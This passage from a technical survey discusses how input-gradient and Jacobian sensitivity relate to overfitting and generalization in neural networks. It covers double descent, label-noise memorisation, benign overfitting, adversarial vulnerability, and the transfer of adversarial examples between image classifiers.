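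The second comparison concerned data augmentation, in which the network trains on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the pictures. Augmentation reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm. Few of the augmented networks reached 100% accuracy on the original training pictures, which could have narrowed the gap by itself, but Novak and colleagues confirmed that these networks also had higher test accuracy. But augmentation also teaches a network which changes leave the category the same, and this could improve accuracy even if smaller gradients have no effect.

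In the third comparison, ReLU networks had smaller gaps and smaller Jacobians than networks built from HardSigmoid units, which might be expected to be less sensitive because their output is bounded between 0 and 1. In the last comparison, training on small batches gave smaller gaps and smaller Jacobians than training on all 50,000 pictures at once, which fits Ma and Ying's later theory of SGD. However, the full-batch networks used a different optimizer, L-BFGS, so batch size was not the only difference.

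### Why some misclassified pictures have tiny gradients

The correlation is weaker for individual pictures. The pictures with the largest Jacobians were mostly misclassified, even though other misclassified pictures had the tiny Jacobians described earlier. The softmax explains both observations. If zᵢ is the logit for class i and pᵢ is its probability, then

∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇zᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ).

Suppose the network gives one class a probability near 1. The sum is then almost equal to that class's own logit gradient, so the bracket for that class is near zero. For every other class, the factor pᵢ in front is near zero. Every row of the Jacobian is therefore near zero. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so this holds whether the confident prediction is right or wrong.

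Novak and colleagues turn this into an approximate formula by assuming that the logit gradients have similar sizes for all classes and pictures. If p is the probability the network gives the correct class, the size of the gradient of p is then proportional to p(1 − p). That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is either 0.99 or 0.01. The gradient is therefore largest when p is near 0.5, and networks often misclassify such pictures.

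### Steepness or closeness to the boundary

The same formula suggests that the average norm may not measure steepness. For the two-class linear classifier with weights of norm s, the gradient of the probability p has norm s·p(1 − p), which is s/4 on the decision boundary and almost zero beyond a distance of about 10/s. Doubling the weights doubles the height of this peak and halves its width, so the average over many pictures stays about the same, even though the gradient at any single picture may change enormously.

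For large s, the average gradient norm equals the density of test pictures at the boundary. Suppose 10% of the test pictures lie within 0.1 of the boundary, spread evenly over the two sides, and the rest lie further away. The density is then 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 of the test set per unit of distance, so the average gradient norm is about 0.5 whether s is 100 or 200. In a deep network the calculation is only approximate, because the slopes of the logits vary from place to place.

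If this is roughly right, Novak and colleagues mainly measured how many new pictures fall close to the decision boundary, which would account for the correlation. A network that has fitted its training set perfectly makes errors only on new pictures that land on the wrong side of the boundary, and when many do, many more are likely to land near the boundary. This would also explain why the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well in this survey, since it doubles whenever the logits do.

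On this reading, networks with large generalization gaps may have decision boundaries that run through regions where new pictures are common, so the survey does not show that these networks compute steeper functions. Overfitting could put a boundary in such a region, but so could an architecture badly suited to pictures.

### Architecture and training length

An architecture can affect both sensitivity and test accuracy without any overfitting. Forouzesh and colleagues suggest choosing between architectures by measuring output sensitivity before training. If this measurement helps predict test loss after training, at least part of the correlation between sensitivity and test loss must come from the architecture.

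The organizers of a 2020 competition, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, tried to control for this. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) reports that entrants received trained networks with their training data and had to rank them by generalization gap. All the networks had nearly the same training loss, close to zero. Entries were scored on pairs of networks, by how much knowing which network had the larger value of the proposed measure helped to predict which had the larger gap when the training settings were already known. In one set of residual networks, described in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021), the known settings were depth, learning rate and batch size, so a measure that only distinguished deep networks from shallow ones would score almost zero.

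The first runner-up used a form of input sensitivity. *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric* (Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam, 2021) measured how much a network's output changed when its input pictures were altered with standard augmentations. The method's success suggests that sensitivity gives some information about the gap beyond what can be predicted from the training settings. But these augmentations are large changes chosen to preserve the category, so they test whether the network has learned the right invariances, and the result may not extend to small changes in arbitrary directions.

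The length of training is another possible common cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients on test pictures grow during training, so two snapshots of one network can differ in gradient size simply because one was trained for longer. Novak and colleagues trained most networks for the same number of steps, but the learning rates differed by up to a factor of 20 and the final training losses by much more. The logits had therefore grown much more in some networks than in others.

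*Position* (2025) examines many proposed predictors of generalization by changing one training setting at a time while keeping the data and architecture fixed. Predictors that depend on the size of the weights could grow by orders of magnitude while the test error stayed flat, so differences in them can badly mislead. Input gradients avoid one version of this problem because they depend only on the function the network computes, not on how the weights represent it. However, they can still change with the network's confidence, even when every classification stays the same.

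Even with these controls, a network may have a small gradient at the data and a large generalization gap. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) reports that the Jacobian norm and the gap both fell as regularization became stronger, but that some networks had a small norm and a large gap. It suggests that the Jacobian at the measured points no longer reflected the Lipschitz constant in these networks, as happens with the bump function.

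### Testing for overfitting with shifted pictures

Correlations across networks cannot show whether a particular network has overfitted. Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, devised a statistical test for this. They focused on overfitting to a public test set, which happens when researchers choose models by their scores on the same set year after year, until the scores overstate how well the models do on new pictures. They applied the test to ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

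The adversarial examples are shifted copies of the test pictures. For each correctly classified picture, the procedure tries every shift of up to five pixels in each direction. If any shift causes a mistake, the copy that the network misclassifies most confidently replaces the original. Pictures the network already gets wrong stay unshifted. The procedure then estimates the error rate from the new set and compares it with the ordinary test error.

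An attack raises the error rate of almost any network, even one that is independent of the test set, so simply counting mistakes would not work. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore give each misclassified picture the weight 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of neighbouring pictures that the attack would turn into it. For example, suppose four equally common pictures are shifted copies of one another, and a network gets only the fourth wrong. Its true error rate on them is 25%. The attack turns the other three into the fourth, so an unweighted count gives 100%. The fourth picture has n = 3 and therefore a weight of 1/4, which brings the estimate back to 25%.

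Now suppose the test set happens to contain only the first three pictures, and researchers have tuned the network until it gets them all right. The ordinary test error is 0%, but the weighted estimate is still 25%. A large enough difference between the two is evidence of overfitting. To decide what counts as large, Werpachowski and colleagues compute the difference for each picture and use a bound on how far the average could differ from zero by chance.

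The weights are correct only if a shifted photograph is as likely to occur as the original. This rules out MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the objects are usually centred. Werpachowski and colleagues also assume that every label is right, so the test does not apply to memorised label noise.

The researchers first tried the test on the ImageNet training set, which any trained network is fitted to. Using all 1,271,167 training pictures, the test detected with 99.9994% confidence that VGG16, a well-known image network, depended on them. It detected no such dependence on the ImageNet test set. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the network were independent of the test set, was at most 0.96 for VGG16. For ResNet50, another standard network, which they retrained 120 times, the p-value was 1.

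This negative result is weak evidence, because the test also failed to detect overfitting to the training set when it used only about as many training pictures as the test set contains. Werpachowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it would be difficult to tune a model by hand to such a large test set, and other studies of ImageNet reached the same conclusion. The danger is more direct for language models, since *Line Goes Up?* (2025) cites numerous studies that found models had learned benchmark tasks during training itself.

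The design of the test matters more here than its result. The weighting removes any vulnerability the network would also show on other pictures of the same kind, so a network passes even if shifts can fool it on all of them. Adversarial errors count as evidence of overfitting only when the network does better on the pictures it was fitted to than on their equally likely neighbours, and the raw size of a gradient does not measure that difference.

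### Transformers and language models

Recent studies have also examined input sensitivity in transformers, the architecture behind language models. None of those described here repeats Novak and colleagues' comparison by measuring input gradients and generalization gaps across many trained language models, so they do not show whether the correlation holds for language models.

The closest theoretical work studies functions of bit strings. The sensitivity of such a function at a string is the number of bits that would individually change the output if flipped. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) presents sensitivity as a discrete version of smoothness and cites Novak and colleagues' correlation as a reason to study it. According to Haris, Zhang and Yoshida's *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), the 2022 paper's main finding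 is that transformers learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, and can generalize even when some labels are wrong.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) explains this preference by proving that, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only with weights so finely balanced that small changes to them ruin the fit. The paper notes that this does not imply better generalization in practice, because real tasks may need sensitive functions. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a related preference in transformers with random weights, showing that low sensitivity can come from the architecture before any learning. The theory predicts that transformers are practically unable to learn to return the first bit of a long string, but they learned to do so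 at the lengths tested.

Low sensitivity can also lead to the wrong answer. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers that train on inputs with randomly flipped bits but must learn the function of the original inputs. For example, suppose the correct output is the first bit, but reversed when the next four bits are all 1. If noise flips each bit with probability 20%, four observed 1s were all 1s in the original input only 41% of the time. The best guess from noisy inputs is therefore always to copy the first bit. This rule is less sensitive than the correct function and wrong on one in sixteen clean inputs. In experiments with functions chosen to have this property, transformers learned the simpler rule.

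Language models convert each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, so researchers can take gradients with respect to those numbers. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the straight-line approximation and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The bound correlated strongly with an existing score for sensitivity to wording. This supports using gradients to predict unstable answers, but a model can be sensitive to wording without having overfitted.

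A model's confidence also distorts these measurements. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) derives an approximation for the Jacobian of the next-token probabilities with respect to the model's last internal state. The norm of this approximation depends on how concentrated the probabilities are. If two candidate tokens go from equal probabilities to 99% and 1%, the norm falls by a factor of about 25. Text that a model has memorised, and so predicts confidently, should therefore tend to have small probability gradients.

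Larger changes may have the opposite effect. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) hypothesises that performance on memorised text collapses after small alterations, while performance on other text declines gradually. It illustrates this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose completions of a Shakespeare poem deteriorated abruptly, unlike its completions of a BBC text too recent to have been in its training data. One pair of texts is little evidence, and completions of the poem had more room to deteriorate if they started out nearly perfect. *Beyond Frequency* (2025) also found different patterns of sensitivity for memorised and other text, in models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but conjectures that redundancy in the text may be responsible.

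If the hypothesis is right, memorised text is like the top of a bump, and a gradient measured at the text would miss the steep part nearby. Averaging over a whole passage is also a problem. Haris and colleagues found that in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma, only five to ten tokens out of 256 had a large influence on the output. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence, so the size of the gradient may reflect a token's position more than what the model has memorised.

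The amount of computation need not prevent a direct test. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) describes how to estimate the Frobenius norm of a Jacobian from a few random projections, without computing the full matrix. A survey would still need many models that differ in how much they overfit. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) made a similar comparison on GPT-2, but measured sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves when the weights change. With AdamW, a common optimizer, sharper solutions had smaller generalization gaps in loss. Sharpness differs from input sensitivity, but Ma and Ying's argument links the two, so this result is a reason not to assume that correlations from small image networks carry over to transformers.

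## What happens to gradients when labels are corrupted or the network grows

In surveys of trained networks, large gradients often accompany poor results on new data, but the surveys don't establish why. Several groups have deliberately caused overfitting, by mislabeling some training examples or changing the size of the network, and then measured gradients or vulnerability to attack. These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used small image classifiers.

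### Double descent and the peak in sensitivity

A network with very few weights cannot fit its training data and also does badly on new data. As the network gets wider, its test error first falls. If some training labels are wrong, the error then rises as the network gains enough weights to fit them. It peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can just fit every training example. Even wider networks also fit every wrong label, but their test error falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

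A common explanation is that a network just large enough to fit the training data has almost no freedom in how it does so, and its output may change sharply between neighbouring points. A larger network could fit the same data in many ways, and SGD tends to find a smooth one. If so, sensitivity to the input should peak at the same network size as the test error.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, tested this prediction. At each training picture they computed the spectral norm of the logit Jacobian J, and they combined the values for all N pictures as a root mean square:

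√((‖J(x₁)‖² + … + ‖J(x_N)‖²)/N)

The empirical Lipschitz constant measures the typical slope at the training images, so the true Lipschitz constant may be much larger.

Researchers trained convolutional networks of 64 widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. To isolate the effect of size, they kept the learning rate fixed and used no weight decay or other explicit ways of limiting overfitting. The convolutional networks had between 510 and about 1.6 million weights. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of labels changed, they reached the interpolation threshold at fewer than 100,000 weights.

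In every setting, the empirical Lipschitz constant rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, and so closely tracked the test error. The peak also appeared when Gamba and colleagues measured slopes at test images, and even at random noise. In transformers trained to translate, the loss gradient also peaked near the threshold. The fall beyond the threshold is consistent with the universal law of robustness, under which networks with more weights can memorise data more smoothly.

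Logit scale could account for some of the rise. A network too small to fit the wrong labels makes many low-confidence predictions, which have small logits. The fall is harder to explain this way, because wider networks fit the data sooner and their logits then have longer to grow. That should make the logit Jacobian larger, but it gets smaller.

The way sensitivity changed during training also depended on network width. In networks well below the threshold, it levelled off early, along with the training error. Near the threshold, it kept climbing as the networks slowly fitted the remaining examples. The widest networks fitted all the examples quickly, and their sensitivity then rose only slowly. Gamba and colleagues suggest that these networks stay smooth because their weights don't have to move far from their small starting values. In almost every layer, the weights moved the greatest relative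 distance in networks near the threshold.

Ma and Ying's theory of SGD does not predict the fall, because their limit on gradients grows steadily with the number of weights. Gamba and colleagues derived a different limit for squared-error loss. Near a solution, and ignoring smaller terms, the average squared loss gradient is at most

2 · (‖W₁‖²/r²) · L_max · tr(H)

where W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix, r is the length of the shortest training input, L_max is the largest loss on any training example, and tr(H) is the total curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. The curvature peaked near the threshold too. However, L_max approaches zero in any network that fits its training data closely, so the limit forces the loss gradient towards zero however steep the outputs are. It therefore gives only a partial explanation of why wide networks compute smoother functions.

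### How wide networks memorise smoothly

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, found that wide networks don't memorise noise the way the bump function does, with a narrow spike at each wrong label and the correct function almost everywhere else. Researchers had commonly pictured large networks as having such spikes, which would show up in gradients measured close to mislabelled examples.

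Researchers trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, and examined the correctly labelled and mislabelled training pictures separately. To produce images near each picture, they treated each colour channel as a matrix and removed some of its smallest singular values, which contribute least to the image. Removing more of them gave copies further from the original. They joined these copies into paths and averaged the size of the loss gradient along each path.

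The narrowest networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. Near the threshold, the loss changed sharply around correctly labelled pictures and even more sharply around mislabelled ones. In the widest networks, the loss was nearly flat around both. These networks gave the wrong label, with high confidence, to both the mislabelled picture and its altered copies.

High confidence by itself makes the loss gradient small, which probably explains part of this flatness. The loss gradient rose and then fell as the wider networks trained, whereas the slope of the logits in the 2023 experiments kept rising throughout training. But confidence cannot explain why the altered copies kept the wrong label, because scaling up the logits does not move a decision boundary. The wide networks had assigned the wrong label to a whole region around the picture.

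This flatness does not make the networks robust. Gamba and colleagues point out that their random alterations are unlikely to hit the directions an attacker would find. The pattern held under more typical training, with residual networks, data augmentation and the Adam optimizer, but at the greatest distance from the training images these networks made more mistakes and had larger gradients.

Two further experiments showed that a smoother loss does not always bring good results on new data. In one, the researchers changed 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 categories of CIFAR-100. As the networks grew, the loss became flatter around both correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures, but test error fell a second time only in the untouched categories. In the corrupted categories, the smoother networks applied the wrong labels to new pictures as readily as they applied the right labels in the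 others.

In the other experiment, they trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with every label random. Accuracy on new pictures stayed near chance at every width, but the average gradient around the training pictures still peaked near the threshold and fell beyond it. Fitting labels that carry no information about the pictures is an extreme case of overfitting, yet the loss around the training pictures was flatter in the widest networks than in smaller networks that had also fitted the random labels.

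This is strong evidence that a network can have a small gradient and still have memorised noise. It is compatible with Novak and colleagues' finding that networks trained on random labels have larger Jacobians than otherwise identical networks trained on correct ones, because memorising can increase a network's gradient while extra width reduces it. Detecting memorisation from the size of a gradient therefore requires knowing how large the gradient would be in the same network trained on clean labels.

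### Noise that a network cannot memorise

Wrong labels make the learned function steeper if the network can fit them and flatter if it cannot. Suppose the correct label is −1 for inputs below zero and 1 for inputs above it, and an experimenter replaces a share s of the labels with random ones. The average label is then −(1 − s) below zero and 1 − s above it. A function that cannot fit individual wrong labels minimises its squared error by predicting these averages, so its output rises by 2(1 − s) at zero. This rise is 2 with clean labels, 1 when half are random and 0 when all are. A function that fits each wrong label is steeper because it must move up and down between neighbouring points with different labels.

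Khromov and Singh (2023) used a similar thought experiment in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They predicted that as the share of wrong labels grows, the Lipschitz constant rises until the network can no longer fit the labels. Beyond this "memorisation threshold", they expected the function to become smoother again.

They tested this on convolutional networks of many widths, trained on CIFAR-10 with 0% to 100% of the labels shuffled. As predicted, sensitivity at a fixed width rose and then fell as they shuffled more labels. In wider networks, the fall began at a higher level of shuffling. At every level, sensitivity also rose and then fell as width increased, and very wide networks fitted even completely random labels more smoothly than narrower ones did.

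A network trained on very noisy labels can have a small input gradient either because it has too few weights to memorise the noise or because it has so many that it memorises it smoothly. Its accuracy on the noisy training set distinguishes the two cases.

Khromov and Singh measured sensitivity by the largest Jacobian norm at any training image. They criticise averages such as the one Gamba and colleagues used, because an average can be far below the Lipschitz constant. The choice of measure matters little to the main result here, since both groups found a peak in sensitivity near the interpolation threshold.

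Even the largest value at the training points is only a lower bound on the largest value over all inputs. In an example with two-dimensional inputs, Khromov and Singh obtained 135.8 from the training points and 144.2 from a million points spread over the whole region, so the bound was close. For a residual network trained on ImageNet, they blended the photographs that had the largest Jacobian norms and found that the blends typically had norms less than twice those of ordinary training photographs. But no experiment can cover a space of 150,000 dimensions as densely as a plane, and blends of photographs could easily miss a narrow steep region.

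Their measurements also show that most of the steepness in these trained networks came from training, not from the random starting weights. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points grew 63-fold during training in a small fully connected network with 256 units per layer, and 40-fold with 65,536 units per layer. Growing logits could produce such an increase under cross-entropy, but the norm grew similarly under squared error, which penalises outputs that overshoot their targets. These results do not establish that the added steepness came from overfitting.

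### Attacks on networks that have memorised noise

Some networks fit noisy labels exactly and still do well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues investigated whether it is also harmless under adversarial attack. They measured adversarial error, the share of test inputs for which a small change can cause a mistake, rather than gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, for very small changes, this error is closely related to the size of the gradient.

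The simplest experiment used 4,000 training pictures, made by adding random pixel noise to copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1. Some of the labels were then flipped. When the noise was weak, copies of a digit were so alike that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error were low. With stronger noise, the network could distinguish the copies and fitted every label. At intermediate noise levels, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while adversarial error rose steeply.

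The researchers also followed the network during training. At iteration 20 it had learned the correct labels but few of the flipped ones, and attacks rarely succeeded. By iteration 160 it had fitted the flipped labels and had many more adversarial examples. In the network's last hidden layer, most of these lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. This is good evidence that memorising wrong labels makes the network vulnerable, because an attacker seems to succeed by moving a picture towards a mislabelled example it has memorised.

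The effect also appeared on all ten MNIST digits, and in a later version of the paper Sanyal and colleagues (2021) found it in three standard architectures on CIFAR-10. As they randomised more labels, adversarial error rose sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives approximate figures for one of the CIFAR-10 networks, DenseNet121. At a noise rate of 10%, its adversarial error was about 80% when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.004. At a noise rate of 70%, a limit of 0.001 was enough to produce the same error.

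Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, report that a residual network overfitted benignly (it still had good test accuracy) on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to the number of weights, and prove in a simplified model that label noise can harm predictions on new data when a network has only slightly more weights than training examples.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* also compares ordinary training with adversarial training. Sanyal and colleagues randomised 15% of the MNIST labels. An ordinary network fitted all of them, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training pictures, 994 of which had randomised labels. They conclude that adversarial training avoids memorising some label noise, but the amount seems small. If they used all 60,000 training pictures, about 8,100 labels were wrong, since a random label is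 right one time in ten, and the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven out of every eight of those.

Adversarial training may also prevent a network from memorising unusual pictures with correct labels, such as one of a rare kind of cat. This can reduce test accuracy, because the test set may contain a similar cat. In one set of residual networks, the strongest adversarial training reduced training accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% and test accuracy from 95.25% to 81.62%. The gap between the two narrowed only from 4.7 points to 4.4, so the networks fitted the training pictures less well without generalising much better.

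### Why a few wrong labels can do widespread damage

Sanyal and colleagues prove that memorised noise must make a classifier vulnerable if the data fall into relatively few tight clusters, each containing one class. With enough training examples, every cluster contains at least one wrong label. A classifier that fits all the labels then misclassifies a point in each cluster, and an attacker can move any other picture in the cluster to that point. For example, if there are 100 equally common clusters and 5% of labels are wrong, by their formula about 15,200 training examples are enough to put a wrong label in every cluster with 95% probability.

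Real pictures may not form such clusters. Paleka and Sanyal removed this assumption and proved that, for data in any bounded region, fitting label noise makes at least a quarter of new inputs vulnerable once there are enough training examples. The number required depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the region. For images the size of MNIST digits, they estimate more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples if the region is the whole space of possible pixel values.

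The DenseNet121 figures also suggest that crowding, where wrong labels lie close to most test pictures, does not explain why attacks succeeded. If it did, a fourfold increase in the attacker's reach would make up for 4ᵏ times fewer wrong labels in k-dimensional data. In the experiment it made up for seven times fewer, which gives k ≈ 1.4. Photographs vary in many more ways than that, so the network must have been vulnerable at points well away from the mislabelled examples.

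Paleka and Sanyal illustrate how this could happen with a two-dimensional example. All the data lie on a horizontal line 100 units long, with ten mislabelled points far apart. One classifier gives the wrong label only to a tiny interval around each of these points. If an attacker can move an input by up to 0.1, about 2% of the line is vulnerable. Another classifier makes the same predictions on the line, so it has the same ordinary test error, but each region with the wrong label widens just above the line, like a T. If the top of each T is 8 units wide and less than 0.1 above the line, 80% of the line is vulnerable to a small upward move.

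This example may also reconcile the attack experiments with the smooth memorising that Gamba and colleagues observed. A broad region with the wrong label can be flat near the memorised picture and still have an edge close to many other pictures. The example is only an illustration, though, and the boundaries of real networks are much harder to map. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds theoretical support for the danger by describing a setting in which benign overfitting of noise makes vulnerability grow without limit, even though the correct function is smooth.

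The effect of wrong labels also depends on which pictures have them. Paleka and Sanyal compared random errors with human labelling mistakes at the same rates, about 9% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. Residual networks fitted both kinds of noise completely, but random errors made them more vulnerable to adversarial attack. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human mistakes was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. People tended to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few others near them, so memorising these mistakes probably made fewer test pictures vulnerable.

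Memorised noise explains only part of the vulnerability of image classifiers. Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in the standard versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, but report that removing such labels is not enough to make a network robust. They suggest that the remaining vulnerability comes partly from the features networks learn. In support, they found that a network trained on the 100 detailed categories of CIFAR-100 resisted attacks better than one trained on the broader groups, even when both were scored on the broader groups.

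## Why transfer between models counts against overfitting

Memorising wrong labels can make a network easier to attack, but this does not show that most adversarial examples come from overfitting. The main evidence against that view is transfer, where an adversarial example made against one model also fools another.

Errors that come from accidents of the training sample should differ between models trained on different samples. But such models often fail on the same adversarial examples, and often give the same wrong answer, so accidents of the sample cannot be the whole cause. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, compares an overfitted network to a hastily written computer program, which may well have bugs but seems unlikely to have the same bugs as another hastily written program.

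Overfitting could still cause some adversarial examples or make networks more sensitive to attacks that would have worked anyway. How much it could contribute depends on how often examples transfer between models and on what those models have in common.

### Networks trained on separate data

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first compared classifiers trained on the MNIST digits. For each classifier, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would produce a wrong answer, then tested the altered pictures on the other classifiers. Pictures altered to fool a network with 200 units in each hidden layer also fooled a network with 100 units per layer 20.3% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Larger random noise fooled neither network.

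Some of their other transfer rates are less informative, because a transfer rate is evidence of a shared weakness only to the extent that it exceeds the model's error rate on unaltered pictures. A linear classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights misclassified between 21% and 35% of the pictures altered for other models, but it also misclassified about 21% of unaltered training digits.

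Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves to test whether transfer depends on shared training data. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half, then used one of those architectures for a third network trained on the second half. All three misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. The table gives the share of altered test digits that fooled a network other than the one they were made for, with one figure for each direction of transfer. The size of a change is its root mean square per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

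| What differed between the two networks | Smallest changes (size about 0.06) | Enlarged changes (size 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture only | 26.2% and 6.3% | 98% and 96% |
| Training data only | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Both | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of similar size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The middle column understates how much the networks share. The smallest successful change moves a picture just across one network's decision boundary, so another network will classify it correctly if its boundary is slightly further away. Enlarging the changes raised transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data from 5–8% to 22–50%, while noise of the same size caused errors in fewer than 3% of cases. Quirks in one half of the data cannot explain why the changes also fool a network trained on the other half.

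However, the right-hand column shows that the training data mattered a lot. Networks with different architectures shared nearly all their adversarial examples when trained on the same half of the data, but networks with the same architecture shared fewer than 50% when trained on different halves. This would be expected if part of the vulnerability came from fitting chance patterns in each half. Szegedy and colleagues conclude only that adversarial examples are "not just" a result of overfitting, and their figures support this. The exact proportions are unreliable because the experiment used only three small, fully connected networks.

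### Agreement on the wrong answer

Two models might fail on the same picture because both are fragile, so checking whether they give the same wrong answer is a more demanding test. With ten digits there are nine wrong answers, so unrelated mistakes would match about 11% of the time if all wrong answers were equally likely.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a deep network and tested them on a shallow linear classifier. The linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network on 54.6% of the examples that fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of those that fooled both. An RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to certain stored points, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network on 54.3% of the examples that fooled both of them.

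The 11% baseline is too low because some digits resemble each other. Even otherwise unrelated models are more likely to misclassify a damaged 4 as a 9 than as a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues also do not report training these models on separate samples, so some of the agreement could come from chance patterns in training data they shared.

They also trained twelve deep networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training examples, and averaged the predictions. Examples aimed at a single network made the averaged prediction wrong 87.9% of the time, not much less than the 91.1% for examples aimed at the whole group. An attack on one network should have had little effect on the average if each network had its own weak spots, so the randomness of training explains little of this vulnerability. The vulnerability could still come from chance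 features of the training data, because all twelve networks learned from the same sample.

### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both the vulnerability and the transfer to networks being too linear. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the logit is the weights, which are the same for every picture, so a change that lines up well enough with them will harm the classification of almost any picture. Adversarial examples should then fill broad regions rather than the tiny, isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this in a deep network by moving a picture different distances along the direction given by the sign of its gradient, and found that the wrong answers occupied one unbroken stretch.

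To explain transfer, they suggest that neural networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples because it generalizes. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two linear classifiers (logistic regression models) trained on different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s. Their weights look alike, so their adversarial examples are alike too. On this account, transfer results from successful generalization.

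Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, dispute that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples. The original explanation was partly that many tiny changes add up, so vulnerability grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin reply that the classifier's output also adds up over pixels. If both the output and the attack's effect grow in proportion to the number of pixels, their ratio stays the same.

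They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training linear support vector machines (SVMs), one on each size. A linear SVM looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. To fool the SVMs on 99% of test digits, they needed changes of length 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the width of the picture in pixels, both come to about 0.16, so the attack was no fainter on the large pictures, although they had more than 50 times as many pixels.

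Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability grows with image size in ordinarily trained networks, but this is compatible with the SVM result. The growth seems to be left over from the networks' random starting weights, which an SVM doesn't have. An SVM's weights match the difference between the classes, so the terms in its output reinforce each other, and the output grows with image size as fast as the effect of an attack does.

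Tanay and Griffin also constructed two classes of images that a linear classifier can separate without having adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on these images learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. Moving an image along the SVM's gradient turns the right half from black through grey to white, which changes the image's true class. Whether a linear classifier has adversarial examples therefore depends on the data and the weights it learns.

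### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin propose instead that adversarial examples arise when a decision boundary tilts close to the data. Suppose the pictures vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. A classifier with weights (1, 0) uses only the first direction, and a picture at position (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from its boundary. A classifier with weights (1, 10) gives the same answers as the first for pictures whose second coordinate is zero, but the same picture is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from its boundary. The gradient of the logit is about ten times larger, and the accuracy is unchanged.

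Tanay and Griffin found that how much an SVM tilted depended on regularization, which here means penalising large weights. With little regularization, the classifier tilted to fit details of the training data and became highly vulnerable to adversarial examples. With strong regularization, it approached a classifier that compares each picture with the average member of each class. They therefore regard the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting.

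This view is compatible with transfer if the second coordinate carries a weak but real signal about the class, because the boundaries of classifiers trained on different samples will then tilt the same way. If a boundary instead tilts to fit noise in that coordinate, the direction of the tilt will depend on the sample, and examples that exploit it should transfer badly.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

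*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measures how many different ways of attacking a picture two networks have in common. A change can fool a network without following the gradient exactly. If the cosine of the angle between the change and the gradient is α, the loss rises α times as much as it would for the best change of the same length. The paper proves that at most 1/α² directions at right angles to one another can have a cosine of α with the gradient, provided the picture has at least that many pixels. If a fifth of the maximum rise is enough to change the answer, there can be 25 such directions. Doubling the gradient while the required rise stays fixed allows four times as many, so a steep loss gives an attacker more choice.

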